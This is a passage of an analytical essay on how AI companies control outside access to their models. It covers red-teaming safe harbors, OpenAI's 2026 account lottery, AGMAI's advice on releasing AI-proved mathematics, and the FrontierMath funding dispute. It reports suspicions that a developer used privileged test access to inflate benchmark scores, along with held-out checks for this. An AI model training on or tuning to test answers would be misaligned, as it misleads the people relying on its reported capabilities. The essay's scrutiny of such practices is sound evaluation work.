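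Jobs are another reason for caution. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers with connections to elite labs were doing much of the safety work, while many "less elite" researchers feared for their accounts and their chances of being hired by the companies they tested. The fear of not being hired resembles a retention incentive, but a whole career may be at stake, and the fear also affects people who have never had or applied for early access.

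Nobody has counted how many researchers dropped a project or softened a paper for these reasons, but the concern was common in the field. The open letter that accompanied the paper drew about 350 signatures.

### The proposed protections

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would agree not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under American law, companies can sue for unauthorized computer access and for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. To qualify for the safe harbor, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta's and Anthropic's policies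 gave them at the time.

They also proposed a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or restrict accounts for the same kind of work, because a company can stop research without suing. A company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, and each institution would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, a company could approve researchers itself but publish its criteria, answer every application by a deadline, and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. In one version, researchers would register their plans beforehand so that the company could check a flagged account against a stated project.

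These protections depend on what researchers do rather than who they are, so they would most help people without contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the protections have limits. A company could delegate approval to a few friendly universities and leave out more critical organizations. A safe harbor also doesn't give anyone access to a model before release, though they considered it a precondition for fair early access. A researcher who can lose an ordinary account for an unwelcome finding is unlikely to feel free when testing a preview.

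### What companies have changed

In late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere as partial exceptions to the general pattern, but found the scope of OpenAI's promise unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests if researchers reported the results. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering bounties for methods that broadly defeat its models' safeguards, at first only to invited testers.

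Companies have also made it easier to apply. OpenAI made an open call for safety testers in 2024 and also runs a Researcher Access Program. According to the grants directory Granted AI, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits through the program, reviews applications every quarter, and gives priority to early-career researchers with little money or institutional support. If OpenAI follows this rule, it partly addresses the complaint about connections, although OpenAI still chooses the recipients.

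Anthropic also chooses which researchers to support. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes free credits for researchers on "high-impact" projects and names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. A company with limited credits can reasonably prefer promising projects, but "high-impact" is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic may well find a project that makes Claude look useful more promising than one that catalogs Claude's errors.

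### OpenAI's lottery, 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave up some of that discretion. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced on July 29 that 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers would get free accounts through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. By August 10 more than 13,000 people had applied, for as many as 65,000 seats if they all brought four collaborators. OpenAI closed the first wave, put later applicants on a waiting list, and said it would fill the first 10,000 seats by a lottery among eligible applicants. If every applicant was eligible and wanted all five seats, about 2,000 of the 13,000 would win.

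The program gives free use of released models, not early access. Participants got only the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI was already selling, whereas the company has shown unreleased results to some mathematicians. The gift was still substantial. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that a seat was roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, so a full team of five received about $12,000 worth of service for the year.

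OpenAI switched to a first-come, first-served method for the next round. According to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on November 16, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and would award 50,000 new grants from November 23. Each new grant covers ChatGPT Plus accounts, a cheaper tier, for three people. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) that 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined the pilot by then.

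### What a lottery removes and what it leaves

A fair lottery prevents OpenAI from favoring sympathetic applicants among those who enter. Someone who has called the company reckless has the same chance as someone who has praised it, and knowing an employee doesn't help. Nobody can fairly accuse the winners of earning their places with kind reviews, and the winners have no reason to feel indebted to the company for their selection.

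Accepting applicants first come, first served also avoids favoring sympathetic ones, but it rewards people who hear the news early and can apply at once. A professor whose university circulates such offers has an advantage over one who is teaching that day. OpenAI promised qualified people on its waiting list an email before applications opened, which gave them a head start.

Both methods let the company decide who may enter. The July rules limited applications to selected institutions with high research activity. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to its staff, applicants had to be faculty or postdoctoral researchers with a paper on one of three preprint sites in the past three years. Students could join only by invitation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, its help page for the November round, lists seven eligible fields,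 from biology to physics. Computer scientists who study AI can therefore apply, but economists, psychologists and legal scholars who study its effects on society can't, and neither can independent researchers. The rules seem intended more to promote science than to keep critics out, but they exclude many of the people most likely to write about the company's conduct.

OpenAI said at the launch that researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris already had access. The published rules required a degree-granting institution, and the Institute grants no degrees, so OpenAI had apparently selected it separately.

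OpenAI can also change or end the offer. Grants last up to 12 months, and the new ones are worth much less than the summer's, although earlier winners keep their terms. OpenAI's rules for a separate offer of free credits to students reserved the right to "modify, pause, or terminate" that benefit at any time. A researcher who has built a year's work around a free account has a motive to stay on good terms with the company that might renew it. Renewal by another lottery would remove most of that motive if OpenAI promised not to bar anyone for what they had published.

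OpenAI benefits from giving academics free access. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a few free users in a department may lead colleagues to buy subscriptions, and OpenAI also asks participants for feedback on its models. Both sales and feedback give the company a reason to prefer enthusiastic users when it writes the eligibility rules, though neither requires flattering papers.

The program does little for the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues had in mind. Axios noted that it doesn't provide model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) or training data, which people who study AI have long requested. The announced program includes training and technical support, but no added protection for someone who uses a free account to attack the model's safeguards.

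### Using a lottery to measure the effect of access

A lottery can also show whether access changes what people publish, a question the earlier cases leave open. Winners and losers of a fair draw are alike on average in field, talent and opinion of OpenAI. If winners later write more favorably about its models than losers do, access is the likely cause.

OpenAI's own research on the program can't show this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 participating scientists. Of the 251 who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a summary of *Nature*'s coverage, relayed the objection that everyone in the program was already interested in AI. Scientists who had applied and lost would have been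 a natural comparison, because if 97% of them expected the same thing, the 98% would reveal nothing about the program.

A proper test would start with the list of everyone who entered the draw. Outside researchers would collect what each person published over the next year and remove names and acknowledgments. Readers who did not know who had won would then rate each passage about an OpenAI model as favorable, neutral or critical. The researchers would compare all the winners with all the losers, including people who published nothing. Comparing only those who wrote about the models could mislead, because access may affect who writes.

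The numbers are large enough to be useful. Suppose that there were 2,000 winners and 11,000 losers, and that 5% of the losers published something favorable about an OpenAI model. A standard test would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.5% among the winners. Some losers would buy their own subscriptions and some winners would never log in, which dilutes the difference. Researchers can correct for this with a simple ratio:

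effect of access = (winners' rate − losers' rate) ÷ (share of winners with access − share of losers with access).

If 90% of winners and 40% of losers had access, a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the groups would imply an effect of 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 points among the people whose access depended on the draw. This assumes the draw affected entrants' writing only through access. Losers might write more harshly out of annoyance, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

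Lottery winners might publish more favorable papers without being biased, since people who use a good tool every day may honestly come to think better of it. Counting critical papers would help distinguish bias from honest opinion. If winners published more praise and more criticism, access probably gave them more to say. More praise with less criticism would be more suspicious, especially if winners were no gentler on rival companies' models. The organizers could also randomly tell half the winners that their accounts would renew automatically and the other half that OpenAI would decide. Both halves would have the same tool, so any difference between them would come from the incentive to keep access. Research on funding ties in other industries gives reason to expect some effect, but nobody has measured it for AI accounts.

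The 2026 lottery was not ideal for testing whether access softens researchers' criticism of OpenAI. Losers remained eligible for later rounds, and applications reopened 15 weeks after OpenAI announced the draw, so many losers may have had free accounts before either group could publish much. Losers who still hoped for an account had the same motive as winners to stay polite, and comparing the two groups would miss any softening they shared. By November the pilot had twice as many members as the planned first group, so researchers would need to know which members had entered through the draw.

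Random allocation would be more valuable for real early access. A developer with twenty preview places could screen applicants for competence and security, fill ten places by invitation as it does now, and draw the other ten by lot. Both groups would get the same version for the same number of days and publish under the same terms. A difference between their verdicts would measure the bias from the developer's choices, though with groups this small it would take several launches to detect. However, some of the ten drawn by lot would be less useful testers than the people they displaced.

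## Mathematicians chosen to see OpenAI's unreleased results

OpenAI spent much of 2026 in a dispute with mathematicians over who saw its unreleased results and who got to explain them. Early access should distort assessments less in mathematics than in most fields, because a hostile reader can check whether a proof is correct as well as a friendly one can. But mathematicians also have to judge who deserves credit for a result, who had it first and how much it matters, and early readers strongly influence those judgments.

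### The unit distance disproof, May 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof written by AI. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced further results in August, reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

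Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. They included Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and Thomas Bloom, a former critic. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it picked the nine, but Bloom's presence is some evidence against favoritism. A skeptic's approval is more convincing than a friend's, and a company gains little by showing a proof only to its friends because other specialists can find an error soon after.

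The nine could check the proof, but not OpenAI's account of how the model found it. The model reportedly received only the problem statement and produced the counterexample in one attempt. It had no public name, and nobody outside the company could run it. Mathematicians therefore know that the conjecture is false, but have to take OpenAI's word for how easily the model disproved it, which matters more to people who want to know what AI can do.

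Checking a proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit for its ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that she and others had recognized very similar ideas in earlier papers, which the model had not credited. She said that a human who knew those papers and left them out would be guilty of malpractice. Early readers who know the literature well can correct such omissions, though they are most likely to notice missing papers from their own part of the field.

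Early readers can also get a head start on further work. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture* features Will Sawin of Princeton, who interpreted the result and then pursued a question it raised. His work benefited mathematics, but other mathematicians who might have asked the same question had to wait for the announcement.

### Protests, and an advisory board that became independent

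Over the summer, mathematicians began to object to the way companies released results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out of a workshop in the Netherlands, criticized companies for seeking publicity on "market timelines", before mathematicians had evaluated the work. Its signatories warned that such publicity exaggerates the role of automated tools and undervalues the human work behind them. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology, who objected to companies' secrecy, gave *Scientific American* the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that this model had solved three hard competition problems, but did not publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

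A later statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, called on AI companies and mathematicians to deal with these problems urgently. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by September 22, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration on September 11 arguing that using famous open problems to test AI damages mathematics.

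OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members include Gowers, Wood, Martin Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten and Ravi Vakil of Stanford. AGMAI states in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its members take no payment, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. The group has no power over what the companies do. Wood told the Crimson that the members didn't want "any special relationship with OpenAI".

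The group introduced itself on September 21 in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, opens by reporting that a model the company had begun training on August 28 had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release these results.

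For the next 15 days, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved a large number of problems but had few details, so the list of solved problems was itself valuable. AFP's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, told the French Mathematical Society that all his avenues of research were now gone. A doctoral student whose thesis problem was on the list would have wanted to know at once. Anyone who saw the list early could drop a project whose problem had already been solved, or rush to publish a partial result, before colleagues knew to do the same.

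### How independent AGMAI is

OpenAI's choices still influenced who joined AGMAI. The company approached some of the members, who helped bring in the rest. Gowers had already checked the May proof. The two institutions that had access to OpenAI's free academic accounts before the program opened also have ties to the group. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts it and employs two of its members, and the École normale supérieure employs a third. These ties are modest, and they would matter more if the group had been gentle with OpenAI.

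Hairer answered the suspicions the day after the announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had not contacted every member, that only the nine took part in their discussions, and that the Institute provided their technical and legal support. They had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from what he called obvious confidentiality requirements.

He also listed the risks of joining. Nine people can't represent a profession with such a wide range of strongly held views. AI companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, and they have far more resources than the group does. Whatever the group recommends will upset many mathematicians.

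Hairer gave four reasons for joining anyway. He thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor releases if they refused to say how to do better, even if OpenAI was not asking in good faith. He also thought it pointless to ignore companies that had already changed mathematical research. In his view, a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Finally, he had supported a statement telling the companies to act, so he felt it would be hypocritical to pass up the first chance to talk to them.

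Jerome Buzzi, another mathematician, replied under the post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to teach them scholarly standards if they had cared. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize among themselves and study the new tools. His objection is a good one, since OpenAI already employs mathematicians who could have given it the nine professors' advice to cite earlier papers. But AGMAI's recommendations are public, so outsiders can compare them with the company's later conduct, which they couldn't do with private advice from employees.

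### What AGMAI asked for in September

AGMAI published those recommendations on September 29, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Its first request in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) was that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI had just announced that it had done this with more than 100 problems. AGMAI's decision to put this request first suggests that it wasn't trying to please OpenAI.

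The rest of the advice was for companies that continue anyway. They should release significant results as soon as they responsibly can, search the literature for related ideas, rewrite the proofs in readable form, and put them in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Where possible, they should also produce formal versions of the proofs, which a computer program can check line by line.

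AGMAI also asked for information that would let outsiders judge the model. For each result, it asked companies to name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. It asked companies that release many results together to explain how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty their models had failed to solve. Without the number of failures, outsiders could not tell whether 700 correct proofs came from a model that solved 70% of 1,000 problems or a much weaker one that solved 0.7% of 100,000.

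If nobody yet understood a proof, AGMAI wanted the company to pay for efforts to understand it without directing them. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who got the money, rather than the companies or AGMAI.

Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the recommendations, highlighted a simpler idea in them, that AI companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. That would remove much of the need to choose favored readers, because other researchers could look for the results themselves.

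### More than 700 manuscripts, October 6

On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. It published them in its own collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although AGMAI had asked for repositories outside company control.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day. In a statement now included in its *Statements* (2026), it wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that releasing so many files at once demonstrated power, not scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao, whose blog had carried AGMAI's announcement, also published the statement as a guest post.

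AHM complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central request. Hairer had warned that companies would use AGMAI's words for publicity. The complaint is fair about testing, which OpenAI did not stop. But AGMAI had also asked companies to release existing results as soon as possible, and holding the manuscripts back would have left more people working on solved problems. A mass release is also the least selective kind, because everyone gets the files on the same day.

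Unlike cooperation, a boycott would deprive OpenAI of respected names, and nobody could accuse the boycotters of softening their views to keep their access. But a partial boycott would make the selection effect worse. If the mathematicians most critical of OpenAI refuse its invitations, the company will end up with sympathetic readers even if it invites people without regard to their opinions.

### AGMAI's objection to designated interpreters

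Once 700 manuscripts are published, someone has to find the time to read them, work out which ones matter, explain the ideas and connect them to earlier research. By late October OpenAI was preparing to invite particular academics to organize this work, and on October 25 AGMAI published a statement titled *Disadvantages of designating mathematicians for AI output releases*.

Seskir (2026), in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, summarizes two of its sections, "Denied agency" and "Biased selection". AGMAI warned that when a company chooses who interprets its AI's output, it can restrict the mathematical community's agency and encourage researchers to align with the company's priorities.

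The objection about agency would apply even if the company chose excellent and impartial people. Mathematicians normally decide for themselves what to study, and anyone who finds a new paper interesting can start a seminar on it or write a survey. If a company appoints a group before the paper is public, that group will have set the questions and drafted the explanation before anyone else can start. AGMAI had provided a basis for this objection in September, when it wrote that human understanding of AI results must develop in an "organic and community led" way.

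The objection about selection is that a company may prefer to appoint specialists who find its results exciting. Current members, and researchers who hope to be invited next time, would also have an incentive to stay in the company's favor. A lottery like the one for OpenAI's free accounts would help with selection but give the community little more say, because the company would still decide that there should be an official group and when its members could start.

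### The shepherds, October 26

The next day OpenAI announced three more results. The one in mathematics concerned the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction. The one in computer science concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how hard certain computing problems are. The one in physics concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together.

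OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". To turn them into scientific understanding, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organizing a group to study a result. The shepherds also advised OpenAI on how to publish, recommending three different release strategies for the mathematics, computer science and physics results. For the computer science result, OpenAI released both a manuscript and a formal proof. It made sense to let specialists in each field influence the release, since mathematicians can check a proof from its text, while a physics result also requires judging whether the mathematics describes the physical theory that people care about.

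According to Seskir, the groups' conclusions were independent, and OpenAI recognized explaining a result as a contribution in its own right. The company also gave money to the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, for independently administered work on AI-generated results. This was close to what AGMAI had requested in September, which was for OpenAI to supply the money and an established nonprofit to manage it.

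These terms were much better than those OpenAI gave the Sora artists, who needed approval for everything they shared. The new terms reduce OpenAI's control over information but leave selection with the company. Seskir reports OpenAI's admission that choosing the initial conveners shapes who takes part first and who has early access, which is the mechanism critics describe. A convener naturally invites people they know and trust, so one choice by OpenAI can determine a whole group's membership without the company rejecting anyone.

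The mathematicians and physicists who accepted such invitations had good reasons that don't depend on sympathy for OpenAI. The October 6 release showed the problems with publishing a large body of work before any experts are ready to explain it. Few people know a narrow subject well enough to understand a new proof quickly, and if they start early, they may save hundreds of colleagues months of work. They can also tell the company that its manuscript is unreadable or fails to credit someone while it can still fix the problem.

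OpenAI does not have to choose the conveners either. A learned society could name them, or an institution like the Simons Foundation could run an open call under a promise of confidentiality. That would take longer, which matters when others are working on the same problem, and it would still leave some specialists out. But OpenAI would no longer choose the people who explain its achievements.

Seskir is more worried about such arrangements becoming permanent. If one company controls both the strongest models and the setting where scientists discuss the models' output, research that shows off its products may get privileged support, while other questions may become harder to pursue. He also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's finding that established scientists receive a disproportionate share of recognition. Inviting prominent conveners would probably add to that advantage, because their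 names would be on the first accounts of a result.

### What anyone can check and what depends on judgment

The computer science result lets readers separate the truth of a theorem from judgments about it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held, roughly, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a fixed positive constant.

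OpenAI's model disproved this by finding a faster algorithm. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, describes the version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most

2 to the power C × n × (log log n)² ÷ √(log n),

where C is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C × (log log n)² ÷ √(log n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and the hypothesis is false.

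Lean checks each deduction, so the check doesn't depend on whether the first human reader liked OpenAI. People still have to confirm that the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT and measures running time in the usual way. Anyone with the right training, including people OpenAI would never invite, can do this from the public files.

No program can check how much the theorem matters. If C is 1, the logarithms are in base 2, and the slower-growing factor is ignored, then for more than a few variables the formula beats 2ⁿ only when n exceeds 2 to the power 65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. OpenAI's manuscript gives a sharper bound, with log log n in place of (log log n)², which beats 2ⁿ once n passes 65,536 under the same assumptions. The notes on the Lean proof do not describe it as covering the sharper bound. The real constants may be quite different, but neither version of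 the theorem by itself guarantees a faster program for any practical task.

One expert could therefore truthfully tell a journalist that AI had overturned a basic assumption about the limits of computation, while another could truthfully say that the same correct theorem would not make any working program faster. If OpenAI let only the first expert see the result early, the public would get an accurate but one-sided account on announcement day. The same applies to claims about how original a proof is, or whether it shows that a model can reason like a mathematician.

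Early access can complicate disputes about who proved a result first. In *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, published in the Russian science magazine N+1, Самойлова (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis independently and at the same time. Two separate disproofs make the result more secure, but the claim of independence would be harder to defend if outside experts had read one company's manuscript and then talked to researchers at the other. A company can protect itself by recording who saw a result and when, and publishing that record would also answer some questions about favoritism.

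So far there is no good evidence that early access made mathematicians' assessments more favorable. Wood criticized the missing credit in the May proof, and AGMAI opposed OpenAI's basic practice even though the group existed because the company had asked for advice. But AGMAI's members, like the best-known reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra, have little to lose by speaking out. Independent ratings of the three October results by specialists outside the groups would be a better test.

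### First Proof, where academics set the terms

Mathematicians have also tried setting conditions for the companies instead of accepting the companies' conditions. First Proof, run by a team of 11, tests AI on research mathematics. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the team used ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to larger theorems) from papers its members had written but not yet released. The models therefore could not find the proofs in the literature. Anyone could try to prove the lemmas with AI within a week.

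OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Between them, the two systems solved up to eight, at least partly. Publicly available models had solved only two in the team's trials, and outsiders who linked several models solved one more.

The mathematicians could not tell why the companies did so much better. The companies might have used stronger unreleased models, better software around the models, or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Google said that no human had intervened, but nobody outside the company could verify this. The same difficulty had arisen in May, when the disproof was public but outsiders did not know how the model had found it.

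For the second round, the team decided that a company entering an unreleased model must package it so the team could prompt it directly. "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it," said Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team. Under this rule, academics choose the problems, run the model and see its failures as well as its successes. This would provide much of the information that AGMAI later asked companies to disclose. It also reverses the usual arrangement, in which a company decides which outsiders see which outputs.

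The rule only works if companies agree to it. They have reasons to refuse, including the cost of preparing a model for outsiders and the risk of an embarrassing score. If companies withhold the strongest models, a fair test will provide little information about the frontier.

The first round also showed that checking proofs can take a lot of work. The models produced thousands of pages of worthless argument, according to Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, and some of their mistakes were hard to find. Formal proofs reduce this work, but proofs written only in ordinary prose depend on scarce expert attention, so the choice of reviewers matters.

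First Proof planned to hire anonymous reviewers for the second round and pay them with a mixture of grants and donations from AI companies. The donations create a possible conflict of interest. Anonymity partly addresses it, because a company can't reward or punish a reviewer it can't identify. The team could also hide which company's model had written each proof, so that reviewers could favor a donor only if they recognized its model's style.

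## Benchmark makers with private ties to developers: FrontierMath and LMArena

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models by score. Its maker controls things a developer would want, such as the questions, the answers and extra practice runs. In the two disputes below, the benchmark maker grants privileged access to the developer.

Benchmark scores carry weight because they are the shortest answer to whether a new model is good. Developers put their best scores at the top of launch announcements. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in its opening paragraph. Reporters repeat such scores the same day, and reference sites such as Our World in Data, which notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, publish them for general readers. By then, the scores often appear without details of who ran the test and how much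 computing the model used.

### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when models had nearly perfect scores on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write new, unpublished problems with answers that a program could check. Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems.

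According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark, paid for 300 problems and owned them. It could read the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors, and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

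The contract also prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November release and got it shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

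### The contributors' complaint and Epoch's apology

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed nondisclosure agreements and avoided email and shared editing sites to keep the problems confidential, while OpenAI had most of the answers.

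Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply. He wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was providing money, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. He said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal. The contract explains only part of the failure, because Epoch later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

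Some commenters on the post thought that mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark to help the public notice dangerous advances, and that some would have refused to help a developer make those advances sooner. Others thought the benchmark was still worthwhile because it informed the public about what models could do.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has since been more open. When Elon Musk's company xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and xAI's gift of computing credits in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and said it had signed no nondisclosure agreement and would publish any result. Despite the payment, Epoch reported a score of only 2% on the hardest tier, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems.

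### o3's announced score and Epoch's own test

In the December presentation, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing per problem. He said every product then on the market scored below 2%. Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

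Epoch published its own test of the released o3 on April 18, 2025, in which the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score as well as the 25% that made the headlines. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap between Epoch's 10% and OpenAI's 25% as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* called the 25% a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing than the one on sale.

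Epoch had taken no part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power. It had also used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

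Memorization doesn't explain these gaps well, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorized them should have done well there too. But access to the problems let OpenAI run the test itself, choose the settings and announce a record four months before Epoch published its own result. A competitor without the problems would have had to wait for Epoch's result.

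### Whether OpenAI misused the problems

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on FrontierMath. Besiroglu said the company had verbally promised not to, and OpenAI staff later denied using the benchmark to guide o3's development in any way. Critics wanted the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check and that developers often train on test problems without noticing.

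The held-out problems allow a better check, but they were not ready for o3. Besiroglu's apology described them as an existing safeguard, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing them. Glazer personally believed o3's score, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

In 2026 Epoch compared GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its performance on problems Epoch had held out. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025, also with OpenAI funding.

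| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the figures in the first column should be higher. They are higher in Tiers 1–3 and lower in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. About three would be expected by chance.

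These comparisons could miss a modest advantage. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a test of this size would reliably detect only an advantage of about 20 points or more. OpenAI could also read every problem statement in Tiers 1–3, including the held-out ones. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions, but it has only 48 problems.

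OpenAI could also have run many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept the changes that raised the score, a use that several LessWrong commenters considered more valuable than training on the problems. No held-out set can detect this, because a model improved this way would also do better on held-out problems. Its score would correctly describe its ability on problems of that kind, but OpenAI would have had a development tool that its competitors lacked. The fairness claim is therefore well supported for FrontierMath, while the distortion claim remains unproven.

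### Errors in the answers, and a saturated tier

OpenAI's access also had a benefit for everyone. A developer that could read the official solutions was in the best position to notice when its model was right and the answer key was wrong. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than expected while testing its models, and Epoch then began an independent audit. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

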